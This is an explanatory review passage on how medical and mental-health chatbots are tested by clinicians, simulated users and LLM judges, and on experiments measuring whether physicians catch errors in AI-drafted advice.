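Experts also red-team the system. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios, and the team tested eleven models on a random 690 of them. They made scenarios harder by rewording them, changing the patient's demographic details, leaving out context or adding conflicting facts. Mean scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.97 but scored zero on at least one scenario, which shows that a high average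 can hide a complete failure. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, so their ranking of the models deserves less weight than this finding about averages.

Another task is to set the escalation rules, which determine what should send a case to a person, who that person is and how fast they must respond. Broader rules catch more people at risk but can overwhelm staff with false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. For every 100,000 messages, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 45 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A much larger share of the alarms would be true in a mental health clinic, where more of the patients are at risk, so a clinic may have enough staff to apply a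 rule that a general chatbot company couldn't.

Coaches need test cases at the limits of their competence, such as a client who asks about changing jobs and then starts talking about not wanting to wake up. They have to agree in advance when coaching should stop and who should take over.

### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

The most detailed test of medical advice is NOHARM, from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It is based on written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient and the specialist answers from the records. Three physicians picked candidate cases from 4,356 consultations and altered details so that nobody could recognise the patients. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and the team kept ten in each of ten specialties. The specialists also chose ten changes to each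 case that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history, which added 1,000 variants to the 100 original cases.

Scoring required a list of everything a doctor might plausibly do in each case. Eight language models suggested 17,278 actions, good and bad. A physician used two of the same models to merge similar suggestions, which left 4,249. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

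- A score of 7 or more means that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a *harm of omission*.
- A score of 3 or less means that the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is a *harm of commission*.
- Scores of 4 to 6 are uncertain and count as neither.

The farther an action's rating is from the middle of the scale, the more severe the error. Omitting an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, is potentially severe. Wu and colleagues labeled an error "severe" only if all three physicians agreed on that label, and otherwise moved it down a level.

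In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wants to continue the treatment. The answer from GPT-5.5 was to cancel the next dose, involve her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist. The answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, was to give the infusion more slowly, with other drugs to dampen a reaction. The researchers present this as the weaker answer, though it could appeal to a doctor whose patient wants the treatment.

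The team has updated the test since its first release. It ran most of its main comparison in May and June 2026, covering 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools that look up medical literature before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across systems, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Every system gave worse advice on the variants than on the original cases, although the right answer was the same.

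Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and they are the type of error that review before sending is worst at catching. The proportion may be somewhat inflated, because an automatic grader matched each answer to the list of actions and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which an experienced doctor might supply without prompting, but a patient reading the same answer at home probably wouldn't.

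Wu and colleagues also assessed the potential harm of doing nothing, which was severe in 37% of cases. All the models did better. The comparison is fair where a patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but less fair where a doctor would have answered the same week. The researchers caution that their percentages describe a chosen set of cases and are not rates of harm in real care.

The same paper includes a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, each of whom wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians who used the chat window sent fewer than two messages per case on average, and they often left out good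 recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's responses in those chats. The study is evidence that the tool is useful to doctors on written cases, but it doesn't show that their oversight made the tool safer, because it had no arm in which the model's plan went ahead unreviewed and no patient received any of the plans.

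Patients' own questions test models differently because they come without a doctor's summary. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) describes a study by Draelos and colleagues, who put 222 such questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model. All four models are now old, but the results show that a system used by the public can fail on ordinary questions that were not designed to make it fail.

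### Simulating people at risk of suicide

VERA-MH, from the American mental health company Spring Health, tests how a chatbot responds to people who may be suicidal. A language model plays the person, guided by one of 100 personas, and talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. Clinicians set the mix of personas at 30% high risk, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% no risk, and checked the final list. The personas also differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and how openly they disclose suicidal thoughts.

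Another model, the judge, then rates the conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the person to human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. For each criterion, the judge answers narrow, mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with the most serious failures. As soon as it finds a failure, it records a rating and moves to the next criterion. Developers can therefore see which mistake caused a bad rating, which a single overall score would not show.

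In early tests, the judge often disagreed with clinicians. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated a first set of conversations. The judge gave the same rating as a clinician 60% of the time on how supportive the chatbot was, but only 41% on how well it probed for suicide risk. The clinicians didn't agree much with one another either.

The team tightened the questions and tried again. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using an earlier set of ten personas. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. The clinicians reached 0.77 among themselves on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, as kappa does. A GPT-4o judge reached 0.81 against their majority view. Without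 the correction for chance, the judge gave the same rating as an individual clinician about 83% of the time.

This large improvement makes the judge a reasonable stand-in for these particular clinicians. Clinicians elsewhere might agree less, because these all worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric together, with feedback between batches. When a majority of the clinicians rated a reply as having a high potential for harm, the four judge models that the team tried gave the same rating only 77% to 85% of the time. A developer who relied on the judge alone would have missed roughly one in five of these replies.

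The simulated users are a weaker part of the test. Clinicians found their general presentation mostly realistic but their writing style only somewhat so, and complained that the users repeated themselves. More seriously, the amount a simulated user disclosed matched its instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. Chatbots have the most trouble recognising suicidal thoughts in people who hide them, so a test in which simulated users reveal too much will make a chatbot look safer than it is. Spring Health has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have said, but the published agreement figures come from the older version.

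The results for the chatbots were still worrying. The GPT-4o judge rated half of the 90 conversations as having a high potential for harm because the chatbot failed to ask whether the person was suicidal or currently unsafe. Belli and colleagues have since run the larger version of the test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. They put the cost of testing one company's model at about $220, so a clinic could afford to repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model.

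### OpenAI's revision of ChatGPT

OpenAI has used clinicians on a larger scale, both to test a model and to change it. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The clinicians wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's replies, rated their safety and gave general advice. The company used detailed descriptions of good and bad behaviour to teach the model and measure its progress. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

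OpenAI estimates from recent live conversations that its new model's replies fall short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often than those of the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Clinicians also graded more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The two ranges use different baselines and different conversations, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the larger claim is wrong. The clinicians' range is safer to quote because people with relevant training read the replies.

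Both ranges are relative and don't show how many bad replies remain. In OpenAI's automated test on suicide and self-harm, the new model complied with the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 hard conversations, up from 77%. About one reply in eleven still fell short. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

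The larger problem is that OpenAI evaluated its own model. It wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them, chose the conversations and published the results. A model trained to meet a set of standards will do better on a test of those standards, whether or not they describe what helps a person in distress. The company also did not report what happened to the people in the live conversations, so its figures measure the quality of replies rather than harm. In a separate post about risk that becomes clear only over many messages, OpenAI again relies on internal testing, and the work so far covers only self-harm and harm to others.

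### When the graders disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. There were only two possible answers, so if clinicians called half of the replies undesirable, two of them would agree by chance half the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, well below the 0.77 that Spring Health's clinicians reached on a similar scale. If the split between desirable and undesirable replies were less even, chance agreement would be higher and the kappa lower.

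Some of this disagreement probably comes from carelessness or vague instructions, which training and narrower questions can reduce, but some reflects real differences in professional judgement. For example, one therapist may find a second direct question about suicide thorough, while another finds it mechanical. Even among Spring Health's trained clinicians, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale, partly because a single rubric item can move a reply from one end to the other. A hospital that hires one expert to grade its chatbot may therefore get a very different result than it would from another expert.

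The way a study combines its experts' ratings also affects how many severe errors it finds. If each of three graders independently recognises 80% of the truly severe errors, all three will recognise the same error only about 51% of the time, while at least two will do so about 90% of the time. NOHARM required unanimity, so its severe errors are more credible but probably fewer than a majority vote would have found. Its physicians did agree closely, with all three ratings within a three-point band for 95.5% of the actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate. However, rating a specific action, such as ordering a urine test, is easier than rating the tone and safety of a whole conversation.

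Using a language model as the grader removes visible disagreement but can hide a shared mistake. Feier and colleagues had GPT-5 grade first and people check about 10% of the results, including all the high-risk cases. Most of the corrections concerned situations such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where GPT-5 had given too much credit to kind, well-phrased replies that left out a necessary safety step.

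### From the test to the patient

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether a model's knowledge reaches the people who use it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on what the patient should do in each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

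The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a group with no set tool. People in that last group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most relied on a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind that choice.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
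|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People given a language model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that information was lost both in what people told the models and in what they took from the replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and they missed it in the rest because of what people had told them. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important facts. Some participants then left the right condition out of their answers even though the model had mentioned it. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation,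 only about a third of them correct, and participants couldn't easily tell which to believe. In one pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated users, the usual shortcuts, would have predicted this result. A model's scores on exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with that model on the same topic. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the simulated users did better and their results varied less. This is a problem for any test in which a language model plays the patient, although VERA-MH scores the chatbot's replies, not the user's later decision.

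The study shows that a model can pass a knowledge test without helping the people who use it. Later tests of a model on its own cannot show that this problem has been solved. The study does not measure harm or current performance. The three models are long out of date, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were healthy people reading a script, who might have paid more attention to a headache of their own.

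Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a finished product, OpenAI's consumer service ChatGPT Health. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's sex or a relative's opinion of the symptoms to obtain 960 answers. In cases that doctors considered emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care 52% of the time. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the test didn't reflect normal use of the service and that the company keeps updating the model.

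That objection is partly reasonable, since in a real conversation the service could have asked questions before giving advice. But real use can also make the task harder. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study gave the models less information than a written case does, and the results got worse. It is unclear whether ChatGPT Health does better or worse with real patients than with these cases, and OpenAI's reply did not include data that would settle the question.

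### What a good result rules out

Expert testing is good at finding frequent faults in the situations it covers. If a chatbot fails to ask about suicide in half of its test conversations, a clinic doesn't need a trial to decide against using it. Errors also tend to cluster on particular questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions on radiology. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error when they had no reference material. A hospital can collect such questions and use them to check every new version of a model.

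The test has to use the same system that people will get, with the same instructions and documents. In Wind and colleagues' study, the material given to the models accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family accounted for only 8%. A supplier's test of the bare model is therefore weak evidence of how a hospital's version, with its own guidelines attached, will perform. The hospital should also keep some test cases secret. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their test cases and showed that a model trained on these could score almost perfectly on them but not nearly as well on the rest.

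A clean result is much weaker evidence about rare faults. Of the 200 conversations in a standard VERA-MH run, 180 involve a persona at some risk. If the judge finds no dangerous replies in those 180, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. If the judge misses one dangerous reply in five, that limit rises to about 2%, or 20 in every 1,000 conversations with people at risk. The real limit is higher still, because conversations with the same persona are not independent and no set of personas covers everyone (the validated version had none under 18).

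More test conversations would reduce this uncertainty, but other gaps would remain. Each VERA-MH conversation starts fresh, so the test can't detect a dependency that grows over several weeks. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a wide range of real users before release, which would show whether people supply the facts a model needs and act on its answer. Such testing still differs from treating patients, and people who are acutely suicidal can't safely take part.

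VERA-MH also evaluates only the chatbot's words and does not test any process for passing a case to a person. A chatbot could get the best rating for guiding someone to human help even if the clinic's alert goes to an inbox that nobody reads at night. The clinic can check for this before release by sending a mock alert at three in the morning and timing the response.

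## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Expert testing can show how many bad drafts a model produces, but not what share of them clinicians correct. Ordinary use doesn't show this either, because nobody knows which drafts were bad. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they know where the errors are, usually because they put them there. The results are mostly discouraging. The experiments were small and took place outside patient care, and in several of them researchers couldn't tell whether a reviewer trusted the model too much or didn't know the answer.

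### Physicians editing drafted messages

An early study used GPT-4 in 2023, so its error rate is out of date, but its findings on how physicians edit are still useful. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six radiation oncologists to answer messages from invented cancer patients. GPT-4 had written the 100 cases, and an oncologist had edited them for realism. The physicians first replied as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each physician worked through 26 cases, for a total of 156 assessments.

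In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the physician judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one that it posed a risk of death. These figures count assessments rather than drafts because 56 of the drafts went to two physicians, who could both flag the same draft or disagree about it. Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey its urgency. Errors of medical fact were less of a problem.

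The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were also similar in content to the drafts, and clearly different from what physicians had written unaided. GPT-4 was less likely than the physicians to tell patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, and more likely to offer education and self-care advice, and these differences remained after editing. Agreement between physicians on what a reply should contain rose from a kappa of 0.10 without drafts to 0.52 with them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the physicians had adopted the model's assessment of the patient, instead of using the draft only to help word their own.

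More agreement could be an improvement, since a hurried 34-word reply is a weak benchmark. But if six physicians all lean towards the same draft, they will also do so when the draft is wrong. We can't tell from the study how often that happened, because the physicians who flagged dangerous drafts were also the ones editing them, so any danger a physician overlooked was missing from that physician's count.

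Researchers can measure which errors reviewers miss only if they already know where the errors are. Biro and colleagues ran such a test in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The summary does not name the model. For each error, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to address it. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four.

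A second summary, by the clinical reference service epocrates, reports that 13 to 15 physicians missed each error and that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited, which is seven to nine physicians per draft. So for each error, four to eight physicians edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats an edited draft as a reviewed draft would count these cases as successes.

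Of the 20 physicians, 95% agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Yet most of those who called the drafts safe must have sent several flawed ones, which should worry anyone who evaluates a pilot by asking clinicians whether they feel in control. The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only four errors, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot.

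### From missed errors to messages sent

Combining the two studies gives only a tentative estimate. If 7 drafts in 100 are unsafe and reviewers miss 65% to 75% of them, about 4.6 to 5.3 unsafe messages in every 100 would still reach patients, and reviewers would catch roughly two.

This calculation illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any real hospital. The 7 comes from cancer specialists judging drafts written by GPT-4, and the 65% to 75% comes from primary care physicians facing errors that researchers had planted. The result may be too high if potentially fatal drafts are easier to notice than planted errors, or too low because the 7 leaves out dangers the cancer specialists missed. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies.

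Even a reliable version of this figure would need to be compared with the rate of unsafe replies when physicians write without a draft. If they send 2 unsafe replies in 100 on their own, the reviewed tool more than doubles that number, but if they send 8, it cuts the number by more than a third. The reviewers perform equally well in both cases, stopping two messages, but a hospital ought to reject the tool in the first case and might well adopt it in the second.

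A much larger study doesn't fill this gap, because it judged model-written drafts against the replies physicians had sent and so can't show how often those replies were themselves unsafe. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the study covered 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* lists the models as Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller ones, and notes that the drafts often introduced errors and irrelevant details and often failed to ask follow-up questions. The researchers conclude that editing may take longer than writing from scratch, which would fit the low uptake of drafts in live pilots that *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes.

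### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that bears on whether physicians miss errors because nobody has taught them how language models fail. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

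Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources available. For half of the physicians, the recommendations had no errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group then graded the answers, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

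The physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Physicians who received only correct advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. If the wrong advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the gap on those cases was about 28 points, twice the average.

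Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the training helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It does show that 20 hours of training, far more than most hospitals would give staff before a pilot, doesn't guarantee that physicians will reject wrong advice.

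### Would wrong advice from anyone have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the trial's interpretation. They argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so a lower score after wrong advice need not reflect special deference to a machine. A physician who reads a false statement in a textbook will also tend to make a worse diagnosis.

The trial's design supports much of this objection. Its control group received correct advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. For example, if physicians would score 70 on one of the altered cases on their own, 85 with correct advice and 57 with wrong advice, then 15 of the 28 points between the groups are lost help and 13 are harm. If they would have scored 57 on their own, the wrong advice would have done no harm, but the trial would have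 reported the same gap. Testing whether it mattered that the errors came from a machine would also have required a group that received the same errors from a human colleague.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), stated in advance that larger differences in score would indicate stronger automation bias. This was good practice because it stopped the researchers from choosing an interpretation after seeing the data, but it also meant that any gap would count as automation bias. The trial's protocol, also titled *Trust or Verify?*, partly addresses this problem, because the researchers intended the errors to be ones that trained doctors could identify. If they could, lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for missing them.

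The choice of remedy depends largely on why the error got through. Reviewers who trust the AI too much may need a warning or a different interface, but a reminder to stay critical won't help reviewers who don't know the answer. They need more time, better references or a specialist.

Two kinds of evidence help separate these explanations. The first is experiments that include people working unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than no advice, although this doesn't show that wrong advice from a machine is worse than wrong advice from a person.

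The second comes from *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), in which 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The researchers randomized whether the physician saw this display in each consultation. When the display was off, the software still generated suggestions in the background. This unusually good control let the researchers count how often physicians made the same mistake as the model without having seen its suggestion.

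| | Physician could see the suggestion | Suggestion stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, physician's first diagnosis matched it | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Model right, physician's first diagnosis matched it | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Physicians accepted 57% of the wrong suggestions they saw, but they made the same errors 40% of the time when the suggestions were hidden, presumably because the same symptoms mislead both physicians and models. Without that comparison, a reader would probably attribute the full 57% to misplaced trust. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about -3 to +37, so it isn't statistically significant. There may be some over-reliance, but the experiment is too small to be sure.

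The bottom row of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows that seeing a correct suggestion raised physicians' agreement with it by about 18 points, and seeing a wrong one raised agreement by about 17. The counts are small, but they suggest that correct and wrong suggestions swayed the physicians about equally. If so, the display helped because the model was right more often than wrong, rather than because the physicians could tell which suggestions to take.

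The display helped overall. After adjustment, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with the display and 62% without it. Consultations with the display took 11% longer, and physicians rated their satisfaction at 4.46 out of 5. The comparison probably overstates the tool's benefit, because the unassisted physicians weren't allowed to look anything up. The researchers' affiliations also include the company that makes the assistant.

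On the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did about 8 points worse with the display. This may be because a suggestion can do little to help a doctor who already knows the answer, but could lead them to change it. However, Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as easy if unassisted physicians had done well on it. The easy group would therefore include cases on which those physicians had been lucky, which would make the display look harmful, so this finding needs a separate test.

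All of the errors in this study were the model's own, which is an advantage because planted errors may be more or less obvious than the ones a model makes naturally. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also used natural errors. It found that when the model gave physicians a biased answer, their second attempt at the diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The confidence intervals are very wide (one odds ratio of 46 has an interval from 6 to nearly 5,900), so the study supports the direction of the effect but provides almost no information about its size.

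### Giving the reviewer a warning

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the team that ran the Pakistani trial, tested a way to improve review. The trial randomised 72 physicians trained in AI. They again had six cases and could consult recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give physicians a realistic expectation of how often it is right. The second was a rating of the recommendation for each case, averaged from the judgements of three language models from different families and shown as a number and a coloured traffic light.

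Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Zwaan and colleagues' objection applies much less here, because both groups received the same wrong advice and differed only in the help they had judging it. Of the experiments on reviewers, this one comes closest to the comparison a hospital needs, between stronger and weaker review of the same tool. However, it measured scores on written cases rather than harm, and a benefit at the lower end of the interval would be too small to matter much.

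The trial also can't show which cue produced the benefit. The benchmark figure takes almost no effort to display, while the traffic light requires three more models to check every recommendation. If the benchmark figure alone produced most of the benefit, a clinic could do without the traffic light. A trial that tested each cue separately would answer the question.

The traffic light also depends on the other models not sharing the first model's mistake. Tests with planted errors may overstate how often this holds, because ChatGPT did not produce those errors itself and there is no particular reason to expect other models to share them. A natural error often comes from something misleading in the case, which could lead all three checkers to the same mistake and produce a green light for wrong advice. A reader who has learned to rely on the lights might then check that advice less carefully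 than one who never had them. A red light, like the alerts clinicians in Kenya receive from their model, helps only if the reader acts on it.

Another approach is to have the model explain its answers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares explanation formats. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 American radiologists in that experiment each read 20 real cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their diagnoses most, whereas a list of alternative diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. This may be because radiologists can check each step against the scan, while a list mainly looks thorough. But explanations did not help in the study of rare blood diseases, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A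 clinic shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard until it has tested the format it plans to use.

### Who should answer first

A cheaper idea is to have physicians commit to an answer before seeing the model's, so that the model can't influence it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes supporting research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it first.

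Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. One group saw the opinion of a version of GPT-4 with special instructions before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and could revise their answers after seeing the model's opinion. The model analysed the case, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticised each diagnosis.

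Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary sources alone, 82% when they saw the model's opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 points better.

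This seems to be only weak evidence against having the physician answer first. The model working alone averaged 87% on these cases, so a physician who simply copied it would have done well. The researchers planted no errors, and an arrangement that gives the model more influence will look best in a test where the model is usually right. Even in this test, scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after the physician saw the second opinion, though they rose in 36%. To find out which order is safer, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on cases that the model gets wrong.

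The trial also found that a model asked for a second opinion was more likely to repeat the physician's diagnoses if it had already seen them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first, and 48% of the time when the physician's answer was already in the conversation, even though the model had been instructed to ignore that answer. A physician with the wrong diagnosis may therefore mistake the model's repetition of it for independent support. The software could avoid this by generating the model's opinion from the case alone and adding the physician's answer only afterwards.

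One physician in the trial noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. When the physician pointed this out, the model immediately acknowledged the error. Errors like this are comparatively easy to catch because the reviewer can see the fact that contradicts them. A misjudged level of urgency, as in the dangerous drafts that Chen and colleagues found, is harder to catch because no single number contradicts it.

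Review can also make good output worse. Medical Economics (August 2026) describes research in which adding a human check lowered performance on tasks where AI alone did better than people. It attributes this partly to experts' tendency to override advice even when they know it is more accurate than their own judgement. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which teams of clinicians and AI beat both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

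This is a serious argument against assuming that human review always adds safety, but most of it concerns average accuracy. A reviewer who makes 20 good drafts slightly worse lowers the average, but is still worth having if they also stop one draft that would have killed someone. Experiments should therefore count both the bad drafts that reviewers let through and the good drafts that they make worse, and grade each by how much harm it could do.

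### Approval after the conversation

Google's g-AMIE study separated the model from the physician further. The system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviews the patient by text in three phases. It takes the patient's history, asks further questions to test a provisional list of diagnoses, and summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct it. A second program checks every reply and removes any individual medical advice before the patient sees it.

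When the interview ends, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The physician sees both with the transcript on a screen that Google designed with the help of 10 outpatient physicians. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. This means a physician reviews the diagnosis and treatment plan before the patient receives them. No human supervises the interview itself, so a patient who describes an emergency halfway through depends on the software until a physician opens the case.

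The study used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Final decisions were better when g-AMIE interviewed the patient than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career physicians did so under the same restrictions. Overseeing g-AMIE also took physicians less time than complete consultations had taken in earlier research. The researchers caution that the setup doesn't match existing practice and probably understates what the clinicians could do, since most doctors are not used to interviewing a patient without giving advice.

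The screen should help reviewers in two ways. It shows the transcript next to the note, so a physician can check a claim against what the patient typed, and it lets a physician who has doubts choose the follow-up option instead of approving. These features help less when the note leaves something out. In one of the study's examples, the note didn't mention that the patient might need to go into hospital, and the evaluators scored this omission as falling short of the standard of care. Nothing on the screen marked it, so the physician would have had to think of hospital admission unprompted. How many such omissions the approval step corrects remains untested.

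### When errors become rare

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, because they have less reason to expect any. A clinician who finds a mistake in every fifth draft will expect another soon and read accordingly, but if she has approved 300 good drafts in a row, she has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. In 2024, Chen and colleagues worried that clinicians would become less vigilant as their trust grew. Drafts are getting better. When clinicians in the study by Cao and colleagues rated how much editing drafts would need, on a four-point scale, the older tool averaged 2.38 and the two newer systems 1.46 and 1.41.

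*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show that those suggestions caused the later errors.

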